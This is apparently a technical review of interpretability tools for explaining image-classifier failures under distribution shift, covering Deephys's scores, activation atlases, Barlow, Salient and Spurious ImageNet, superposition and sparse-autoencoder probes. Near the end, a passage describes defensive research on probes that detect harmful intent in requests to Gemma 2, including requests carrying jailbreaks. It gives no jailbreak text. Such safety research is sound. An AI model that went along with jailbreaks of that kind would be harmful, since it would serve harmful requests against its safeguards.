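Suppose a neuron's in-distribution averages for four categories are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. On the shifted data they become 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, which rank 3, 1, 4 and 2. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the squared differences have a sum S of 10. For n categories without ties, ρ = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 60/60 = 0. The spurious score is 1. The novelty score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the neuron's highest average is the same as before, though for a different category.

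The table adds three other ways in which the same neuron could change.

| Averages on the shifted data | ρ | Spurious score | Novelty score | Change in the neuron's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | New order, same peak |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Order completely reversed |
| 0.45, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Same order, half the strength |
| 1.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Same order, stronger peak |

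The second row shows a problem with the spurious score. The category that activated the neuron most now activates it least, yet both scores are 0, the same as for a neuron that hasn't changed. This happens because of the absolute value. Without it, the spurious score would be 0 for an unchanged order, 1 for an unrelated one and 2 for a reversed one.

An exact reversal is unlikely with ten categories, let alone a thousand. But with two categories, ρ can only be 1 or −1 (unless the averages tie), so the spurious score is always 0. The score therefore can't be used on some standard tests for spurious features, such as the Waterbirds dataset, which has two categories, waterbirds and landbirds. Most of its training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land.

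Despite its name, the novelty score measures how much a neuron's strongest familiar response has weakened, as in the third row, not whether the neuron has responded to anything new. That fits the familiarity hypothesis, under which a new object shows up mainly as missing activity. But the score is 0 when activity increases, so it can't detect the abnormally strong activations that ReAct clips.

The spurious score can also be high when little has changed. For example, a neuron's averages for four categories might change from 0.90, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 to 0.90, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The neuron still responds strongly only to the first category, but ρ is 0.2 and the spurious score is 0.8 because two of the weak averages have swapped places. Selective neurons in an ImageNet classifier may have hundreds of categories near the bottom of their range, where small differences decide the order.

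### Digits, re-collected photographs and a brain coral

Coloured MNIST is the cleanest test for Deephys because the experimenters added the spurious feature deliberately. When they permute the colours, a colour neuron's ten category averages change order while its peak stays about the same, so it should have a high spurious score and a low novelty score. A shape neuron should score low on both. A random reordering of ten categories gives an average |ρ| of roughly 0.27, which means a spurious score of about 0.7, so a score around there already counts as high.

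Colours that never appeared in training would have a different effect. If the new images contained no pink, a pink neuron would respond more weakly to all of them, which would raise its novelty score. Deephys is meant to distinguish failures where familiar features appear in new combinations from failures where the features themselves are new.

CIFAR-10.2 is a second attempt to recreate CIFAR-10 from the same source, a large collection called Tiny Images, with different people choosing the pictures (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). Sarkar and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, although the neurons' responses had barely changed. They attributed the drop to mislabelled and hard images.

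If an image has the wrong label, the network's "error" may be a correct answer, with nothing inside the network to diagnose. It would be useful for a debugging tool to establish this, but small changes in category averages are weak evidence for it, because the images that the network still gets right dominate the averages. Suppose a neuron normally averages 0.9 on cats, and one shifted cat in ten now activates it at only 0.2. The average falls to 0.83, which gives a novelty score of 0.07, and the order of the categories probably stays the same. Neither score would show much, even if the neuron's response had collapsed on exactly the cats that the network gets wrong. Inspecting the errors one by one, which Deephys also allows, is the better check.

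Work on similar datasets gives some support to the idea that harder images lower accuracy. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) introduced an earlier recreation, CIFAR-10.1. The paper reports that people could recognize all of the images that most models got wrong. This suggests that the models didn't fail because the images were unrecognizable, though the images could still be harder than average. The paper also describes adding half of the new images to the training data and testing on the other half. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The paper treats this as evidence against a large shift, but the test can't rule out much because it added only 1,010 images to a training set of 50,000.

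ImageNet also has a recreated test set, on which accuracy was 11.7 percentage points lower. The new set was meant to match the original on selection frequency, which is how often annotators agree that an image shows its labelled class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) measured these frequencies again and corrected for statistical bias in the matching, which left only an estimated 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. So a fall in accuracy can come largely from how people select the images, and a tool that looks for new features in the network could then find none.

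Sarkar and colleagues also applied Deephys to ImageNet classifiers and shifted variants of ImageNet. In one example, a network classified a picture of brain coral as wool. The winding ridges on brain coral can look a lot like thick yarn. If the neurons that respond to the picture also have woollen things among their top ImageNet images, a user can reasonably suspect that the network mistook one texture for the other, which they could not infer from the output confidence for "wool" alone.

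The user should also check each neuron's weight for wool, since even a very active neuron adds almost nothing to the wool logit if that weight is near zero. The neuron with the most striking pictures may therefore not be the one that changed the prediction.

### Why a neuron's top images can mislead

The images that most activate a neuron depend on which images are available. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can mislead people in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

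Any one of these lists of top sentences would suggest a clear but probably wrong account of the neuron. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of lists of random sentences, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron for a particular concept.

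Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. Nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings, so the few sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble each other, but these sentences differ between datasets.

This matters for Deephys because it also compares top examples from two datasets. Suppose a neuron's top images are dogs in one dataset and rugs in the other. The neuron might detect a shaggy texture that both share, or it might respond to dogs and rugs for unrelated reasons. Or the second dataset might have no dogs, so the rugs rank highest even though they activate the neuron only weakly. The scaled activations help identify this last case because they show whether a rug activates the neuron strongly (e.g. 0.95) or weakly (e.g. 0.15).

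Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, saw the same problem with a different kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Its units, one per pattern, are often easier to interpret than the original neurons. Lim and colleagues trained one with 49,152 units on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only ImageNet images. For each unit, they then collected the images in other datasets that activated it most. These top images showed the unit's original concept if the new dataset contained it. Otherwise, the unit's average activation was low, its top images showed no clear concept, or both.

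They also compared the most active units before and after adapting CLIP to a new task. The adaptation adds a few learned inputs and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. On a dataset of flower species, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, yet almost the same units were highly active for each class before and after. On satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%, an average of 6.9 units per class stayed highly active and 4.1 others became highly active.

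In the flower case, CLIP already had most of the visual features it needed, and Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changed how those features map to classes. A classifier could likewise have suitable penultimate neurons but combine them with unsuitable weights. Comparing the neurons' top images would not reveal that problem.

### Two earlier tools

Four years before Deephys, *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presented an interactive display for comparing whole distributions of activations. Each neuron has a horizontal bar that is darker at activation values that many images produce. Users can place several layers, classes and single images side by side and sort the neurons by, for example, their median activation for a class.

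Park and colleagues illustrate the tool with a fictional security analyst who studies one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel to make a network give the wrong answer. In the scenario, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% test accuracy mistakes an altered picture of a cat for a dog. The analyst plots the altered picture's activations over the distributions for all dogs and finds that many fall far outside the usual range. The activations for an unaltered picture of a cat match those for other cats fairly well.

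Many different patterns of activity can give "dog" the highest score, including patterns that no real dog produces, so the network can label the picture "dog" without responding internally as it would to a real dog. The fictional analyst wonders whether this mismatch could expose attacks in general. But the scenario is only one example, and Park and colleagues report no detection rate or user study.

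NeuralDivergence keeps information that Deephys's category averages lose. In the earlier example, where one cat in ten activated a neuron weakly, the bar would have a faint second patch at 0.2. But the bars don't show what a neuron detects, whereas Deephys gives the user pictures to reason about. Deephys also compares datasets, while NeuralDivergence compares classes and individual images.

Also in 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, took a broader view of a network. They argued that networks rarely use neurons in isolation, much as individual letters tell a reader less than common words do. Their activation atlas is a map of the combinations of activity that occur in a layer. To make one, they:

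1. Ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, and took the activation vector at one random position in each image.
2. Used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. Generated a picture for each cell by adjusting an image until it produced activity like the cell's average.
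5. Labelled each cell with the class it most supports, using an estimate of how much its activity raises each logit.

The researchers used the atlas to find some odd errors. When they compared the activations for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one of the cells on the scuba side looked round, shiny and metallic, and it most strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Another detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark".

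Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two images in five, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that a patch wasn't working just by covering up the original object. Predicting the mistakes from the atlas and then producing them is stronger evidence than a plausible picture. However, the sample was not representative, and the researchers warn that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. They also tested only one network.

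An atlas is harder to use for comparing datasets. It shows only activity that occurs in the sampled images, so an atlas of ImageNet leaves out anything that appears only after a shift. Carter and colleagues suggest making an atlas from an unknown dataset to see which learned concepts the dataset contains. But two atlases made separately can put similar features in different places, which makes the atlases hard to compare. Laying out both datasets in a single atlas might solve this, but averaging within each cell would hide some of the differences between them.

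The atlas's generated pictures may also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that networks process such pictures quite differently from natural images. Deephys avoids this problem by displaying real images.

### Other ways to choose the comparison

Deephys compares datasets, so its user must already have a shifted dataset. *VisCUIT* (2022) describes a tool that compares two subgroups of images within one dataset, one on which the classifier does badly and one on which it does well. For each neuron, the tool computes the share of images in each subgroup that activate the neuron strongly, and it displays patches from the ten images that activate the neuron most. Grouping images by the classifier's performance ties the comparison more closely to its errors, but the subgroups may also differ in many ways that are unrelated to those errors.

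*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) focuses on classes that a network has trouble separating. The tool plots images according to their activations at a chosen layer, measures how much two images' sets of active channels overlap, and displays which channels respond to which classes. It can be used to find mislabelled images. For example, a picture labelled as a cat may be mislabelled if it appears among the dogs at layer after layer. Checking individual images this way would test Sarkar and colleagues' explanation of CIFAR-10.2 more directly than averaging over each category.

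More recent work often replaces neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe how two sets of images differ. For each unit, it computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of activations on the two sets. This is the average of the KL divergences from each set's distribution to the mean of the two, and it is zero if the distributions match. The method ranks the units by this divergence and then checks which set has the higher average activation for each unit.

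The method works even when only a small part of the data differs. In one example, both sets are mostly images of dogs, but a small share of the images also contain a surfboard in one set and a motorcycle in the other. Flora and colleagues tested the method on pairs like this for six types of object. They compared its descriptions with the true differences using cosine similarity between text embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.55, compared with 0.30 for an existing method that captions the images and asks a language model to compare them.

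Flora and colleagues set out to explain differences between datasets rather than a classifier's errors, and a classifier can fail without much change in a unit's overall activations. For example, if all digits are equally common, permuting the colours in Coloured MNIST changes which digits are pink but not how many. A unit that detects pink would then have nearly the same overall distribution of activations before and after the shift, with a divergence close to zero, even though a network that relies on colour would misclassify almost every image. Deephys's spurious score is designed for this case because it keeps the categories separate.

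Researchers also use this approach on language models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs lead language models to activate spurious concepts. It also reports that small changes in a prompt can lower scores on established benchmarks, and that sparse autoencoders can detect these changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning applies here because researchers often name a unit after the texts that activate it most.

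### Whether the neurons caused the error, and whether users can tell

Sarkar and colleagues did not test whether the neurons that Deephys displays caused the errors. For the brain coral, a test could set the suspected wool neurons to their usual values for coral and check whether the network's answer changes. It would also need to make equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons for comparison, since disturbing enough of any layer will eventually change the answer. Without such a test, the texture explanation remains a hypothesis. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) also warns that descriptions of neurons cannot by themselves establish a causal chain from input to decision.

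Later tools come closer to testing causes. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) starts with a misclassified image and searches for a small change to its penultimate activations that would produce the right answer. A positive change means the neuron was not active enough for the correct class, and a negative one means it was too active. A penalty on the size of the change pushes most of its entries towards zero, so only a few neurons stand out. The method then takes the five highest-ranked neurons for each image and counts how often each appears across all the errors in a class.

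This links neurons to the decision, which the images that most activate each neuron cannot do. But a change that fixes an error may not undo its cause. If a patch of grass has pushed the dog logit above the cat logit, the search could restore "cat" by turning down the grass neuron or by turning up a whisker neuron that was working normally, and it favours whichever change has the lower penalty.

*NeurFlow* (2025) describes a check that masks groups of neurons. Most of the images that a ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees had high scores for two concepts, a green background and "pedal" (presumably flower petals). The researchers masked the neuron group for each concept and found that the images whose bee logit fell the most contained the expected features.

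There is also no user study of Deephys, so it is unclear whether it helps people diagnose failures better. Ju and colleagues did survey people about the pictures they generated to show what a neuron detects. The eight computer vision practitioners chose the new pictures over two alternatives 80% of the time. The 20 members of the public chose them 43% of the time, compared with 40% for a simpler version. But the survey asked only which picture was easiest to understand, and a picture that is easy to understand can still lead someone to the wrong explanation.

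Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues ran a harder test with 240 people in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. They made the animals' colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, then trained a classifier on the images. Because they controlled every attribute, they could change one at a time and measure its effect on the classifier. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its answers, and changing the colour flipped 7.1%.

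Each participant saw one of three displays and judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. The simplest display was a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output, with no information about its internal activity. The second had rows of example images for concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the activations of a middle layer. The third showed how an image would have to change to alter the classifier's answer.

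People did better with the sorted grid than with the concepts. The altered images worked about as well as the grid overall, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

The concept display is the closest of the three to Deephys, since users of both must work out a feature from example images that share some internal activity. The comparison is loose, however, because the concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's output and the participants were not specialists. They also saw only one dataset, so they could not see a neuron's top images change from pink 5s to pink 3s. A fair trial of Deephys would give one group the tool and another group the same two datasets sorted by the network's output. Sixt and colleagues released their image generator, which could supply both datasets with a known shift between them.

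## Linking failures to the features neurons detect

Deephys's spurious score can flag a neuron whose ranking of the categories changes after a shift, but the user still has to connect that neuron to particular mistakes. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presents Barlow, a method that starts from a classifier's errors instead. It searches for a neuron whose activation separates a group of images with many errors from a group with few. People then look at pictures to work out what the neuron detects. The result is a rule an engineer can act on, such as "the network often misses purses that have no visible buckle".

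### Searching for features that go with errors

Singla and colleagues used neurons from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to explain the errors of a second, standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image, within a small, fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image. These "robust" networks are less accurate on ordinary images, but their neurons are easier to interpret. When an algorithm changes an image to activate one of these neurons more strongly, people can usually see what has changed, whereas with a standard network the changes tend to look like noise.

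The robust network's neurons therefore describe the images, and the standard network may have no matching neurons. If errors are more common when the robust network's buckle neuron is weakly active, the standard network probably has trouble with purses like these, but it may not have a buckle neuron of its own.

The search has four steps:

1. Collect the images for one class. These can be all the images labelled "purse", to study the purses that the network misses, or all the images that the network calls "purse", to study false alarms.
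2. Record the robust network's 2,048 penultimate activations for each image. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest mutual information with failure, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong.
3. Train a decision tree to predict failure from those 20 activations. The tree asks at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, each comparing one neuron with a threshold.
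4. Report the branches that have an unusually high error rate and contain a large share of the errors.

The standard network's error rate on purses was 30.85%. The tree split the images at an activation of 0.3641 on neuron 1456. Below that threshold the error rate was 41.79%, and these images accounted for 64% of all the errors. It follows that about 47% of the purses fell below the threshold and that the error rate for the rest was about 21%, or about half as high. The pictures suggested that the neuron detects buckles, and Singla and colleagues saw no buckles in a random sample of the errors below the threshold.

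A split like this suggests how a shift could raise the overall error rate. If 80% of the purses in a new collection fell below the threshold and the two error rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 31% to about 38%. This estimate might not hold for other photographs, because the study measured both rates on ImageNet's own training images.

A buckle is part of a purse, so the network can reasonably use it, but it depends on it too heavily. Singla and colleagues call this an overemphasized feature. They also found spurious features, such as greenery for monasteries and dog collars for Rhodesian ridgebacks. The error rate for monasteries rose by 24.84 percentage points when a greenery neuron was weakly active. When the network answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 20.93% of the time overall and 31.84% of the time when a dog-collar neuron was weakly active. The tree cannot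 distinguish overemphasized features from spurious ones, so a person has to decide which is which.

Groups like these seem to be common. Singla and colleagues looked for a branch that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class's average and contained more than 20% of the class's errors. With the deeper trees, they found one in at least 59.6% of the 1,000 classes. Choosing the best of many neurons and thresholds on the same images used to measure the gaps will exaggerate some of them, but the gap for purses is too large for the search to have produced it by chance.

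### Whether people can describe the neurons

Singla and colleagues visualize each neuron using the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where in those images the activation is strongest, and copies of the images altered to activate the neuron more. For example, one neuron's top images all contained sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps showed that it responded to the ground. For another neuron, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one image, its tail in a second and its face in a third. The altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the neuron responds to those parts.

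Crowd workers examined displays for 1,200 neurons, with five workers for nearly every display. For more than 800 neurons, the average ratings for ease of understanding and for confidence were both above 3. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then each studied two groups of images, and ten could describe the relevant neurons in both. The other four had trouble with one group, sometimes because a neuron seemed to represent several things, such as sky and wires.

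However, these results show only that people could think of a description, which may have been wrong. Even a correct description would not establish why the network fails. Purses without buckles may also be softer, smaller or more often partly hidden under someone's arm, and any of these could be the real cause of the errors. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. Editing the buckles out of photographs and measuring the new error rate would be a more direct test.

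### Spurious features behind correct answers

A search that starts from errors can miss a feature that has not caused any yet. Suppose every test photograph of a drake (a male duck) includes water and the network relies on the water. The network may classify all of these photographs correctly, so the neuron that detects water has no connection with errors until the network is given a photograph of a drake on grass.

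Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, raise this objection to Barlow, although Singla was also the lead author of the earlier paper. They rank a robust network's neurons by how much each contributes to a class's logit:

importance of neuron j for class i = (average activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

The average covers the training images that the robust network assigns to class i. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes and asked crowd workers whether each one responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority said that 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the main object, and 93 classes had at least one such neuron. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious neurons among 5,000 neuron-class pairs, affecting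 357 classes.

Singla and Feizi tested whether standard networks depend on these features by adding noise to the parts of each image that a neuron responded to. Each pixel value x becomes x + σzm, where z is random noise, m is the heatmap's value at that pixel (from 0 to 1) and σ sets the noise's strength. They used σ = 0.25, which leaves the content easy to recognize. They chose noise over black patches because a network that has never seen black patches might fail for that reason alone.

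A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding noise to spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Singla and Feizi found similar trends after equalizing the average amount of noise, a check they needed because water usually covers more of the picture than the bird's head and so receives more noise in total. Across all the affected classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

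This is better evidence of dependence than a correlation with errors. But noisy water is an artificial input, and the result doesn't show what the network would do with a clean photograph of a duck on grass or of a pond with no duck.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested networks on real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make the network predict the class. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful spurious feature if the network labels a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird in it "hummingbird".

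A robust ResNet-50 has only 2,048 penultimate neurons for 1,000 classes, and *Salient ImageNet*'s method sometimes labels one neuron as core for one class and spurious for another, even though the two sets of images look quite different. Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. For each class, they calculated every neuron's contribution to the logit and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of contributions that vary most among the class's training images. One component for "hummingbird" picked out bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

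A researcher inspected ten components for each class, at about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked every component marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted 9 million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by how strongly each component responded, and looked for ones without the object. They added photographs from Flickr where OpenImages had too few. They found photographs of bird feeders that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti they labelled "freight car" and plants they labelled "koala". The classifiers chose "hummingbird" even for some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

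A standard accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal these errors. In the training set, this kind of feeder appears only in hummingbird photographs, and the ImageNet test set comes from the same source. A network that predicts "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder therefore loses no accuracy on such a test.

Neuhaus and colleagues used these searches to build Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A network's score for a class is an AUROC, which is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability for a random test photograph of the object than for a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. The table shows the average score over the 100 classes for some of the networks.

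| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 87.8% | 0.879 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, including some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders. A network trained on it has to learn to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds, which may explain the higher score. LAION-2B is a much larger set of captioned web images, but pretraining on it gave a lower score than ImageNet-21k did.

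The scores are useful for comparing networks but do not estimate how often a feeder would cause a misclassification in practice. Neuhaus and colleagues accepted a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers misclassified it. One of those four was the robust ResNet-50 that supplied the components, so its score of 0.630 partly reflects how they chose the photographs.

They also tested whether the components help cause the errors. Removing the spurious components' positive contributions from the robust network's logits raised its average AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The description of the bird feeder component has more support than most descriptions of neurons, because it correctly predicts errors on new photographs and there is some evidence that the component contributes to those errors.

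More recent work has found some of the same features in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the "freight car" feature in a transformer's final layer to three features in earlier layers, one of which responded to graffiti. Ablating a single spurious feature reduced the network's dependence on the spurious cue almost as much as Neuhaus and colleagues' correction did.

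*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches without a human inspector. Its method flags features that a network weights heavily for a class but that rarely occur with the class in unbiased data. It rediscovered two known examples, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many of its new discoveries would be correct.

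### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

One of the Microsoft practitioners noticed that a network seemed to use the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Any short description of such a neuron will be incomplete and may leave out what matters on new data.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns must overlap when features outnumber neurons. This overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from any one input, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

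Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. Stripes produce the activations (1, 0), water produces (0, 1) and a spatula produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both stripes and spatulas, but the next layer can still identify a spatula by checking whether the two activations add up to more than 1.2. The sum is 1.4 for a spatula and 1 for stripes or water, so this rule always works when the features occur one at a time.

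The rule fails on a photograph of a zebra standing in water. The activations are (1, 1), which sum to 2, so the rule wrongly identifies a spatula. The training data included stripes and water, but not together. Superposition can therefore cause errors under shift, as well as make neurons harder to describe.

The first neuron would look like a stripe detector if judged by the wildlife photographs that activate it most, and a spatula detector if judged by the kitchen photographs that do.

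### Descriptions that hold in only one dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT were about song meanings in one dataset and historical events in another. To measure how general the link between a neuron and a concept is, they distinguish global concepts from dataset-level ones. A global concept becomes more common as the neuron's activation rises in any kind of text, while a dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset.

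They tested this with 915 common words. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. A steady rise or fall would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, it occurred for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It occurred in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs.

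The 1.9% figure is far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once, so BERT has some global directions. But most of the links between words and neurons in one dataset did not appear in all the others. A description of a neuron based on training data can be accurate for that data and wrong after a shift, even though the network hasn't changed.

Human annotators also introduce errors. The six annotators varied widely in how readily they found patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets.

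*Salient ImageNet*'s validation does not meet this standard. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that activated it most, and asked workers whether the top five and bottom five showed the same feature. Workers judged that they did for 152 of the 160 neurons. This result supports the descriptions for ImageNet photographs of that class, but not for photographs from elsewhere. Neuhaus and colleagues' test is more convincing because their photographs came from a different collection and did not show the class object.

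### Selectivity, activation and importance

A neuron may have an accurate description and still matter little to the network's answers. It is tempting to assume that the most important neurons for a class are those that respond most strongly to it, or those that respond to little else. A common measure of the second property is:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

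It is 1 for a neuron that responds to one class only and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them.

Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 0.9 for cats and 0 for everything else, and its weight for the cat logit is 0.1. Neuron B averages 2 for cats and 1.5 for everything else, with a weight of 1. A's selectivity is 1 and B's is only 0.14. But on average, A adds 0.09 more to the cat logit for cat photographs than for other photographs, while B adds 0.5 more, so the less selective neuron does more to raise the cat logit for cats.

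*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) compared neurons' activation, selectivity and the effects of ablation in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. To measure the effects of ablation, the researchers removed neurons one at a time and recorded how accuracy changed for each class. They then mapped each network's neurons, placing those that behaved similarly close together, and coloured the map by each of the three measures.

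The three colourings did not match. In the clothing network, the neurons most selective for a class were often not the most active on images of it, and removing them did not necessarily have the largest effect. Removing some neurons improved accuracy for a class. The paper concludes that none of the three measures is enough to establish a neuron's importance. It also cites a 2018 study by Ari Morcos and colleagues, who found that highly selective neurons are not necessarily more important to a network than less selective ones.

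Most of the evidence in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* is visual, and its networks are tiny by current standards. Removing one unit at a time is also known to miss redundancy. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would severely harm performance. Bau and colleagues' ski resort experiment, described earlier, partly avoids this problem because they ranked units by their measured effect on the class and then removed them in groups.

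Barlow chooses neurons for their statistical link to errors, and those neurons are in a different network from the one that made the errors. It therefore does not measure importance either.

### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

If neurons mix several features, it might help to separate the features before trying to describe them. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that Lim and colleagues trained on CLIP, attempts this. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then uses z to rebuild x:

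z = f(Wx + b)
x̂ = Dz + c

W, D, b and c are learned, and f is a function such as ReLU that sets many of the entries to zero. The entries of z are the new units, often called latents, and each column of D is one latent's direction. In the simplest version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z), which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. For the two-neuron layer above, an ideal autoencoder would have three latents, one each for stripes, water and spatulas.

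Researchers hoped that these latents would also hold up better under distribution shift. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that happens to predict the label in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In 2025, two groups tested this on language models.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply anyway. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for an innocent task, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used different collections of prompts, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

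The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes based on a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on shifted ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half that gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored lower than a probe trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on the shifted set. The autoencoder seems to discard some information that hardly matters for familiar prompts but helps under shift.

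The linear probe's near-perfect score left almost no room for the latents to do better, so this task alone can't show which works better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They made or found shifted test sets for eight of these tasks, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on latents often performed worse under these shifts than logistic regression on the raw activations. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

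One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, and its automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most to English and not at all to French.

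The description was accurate for English text but left out the condition that mattered under the shift. Replacing neurons with learned features did not remove the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

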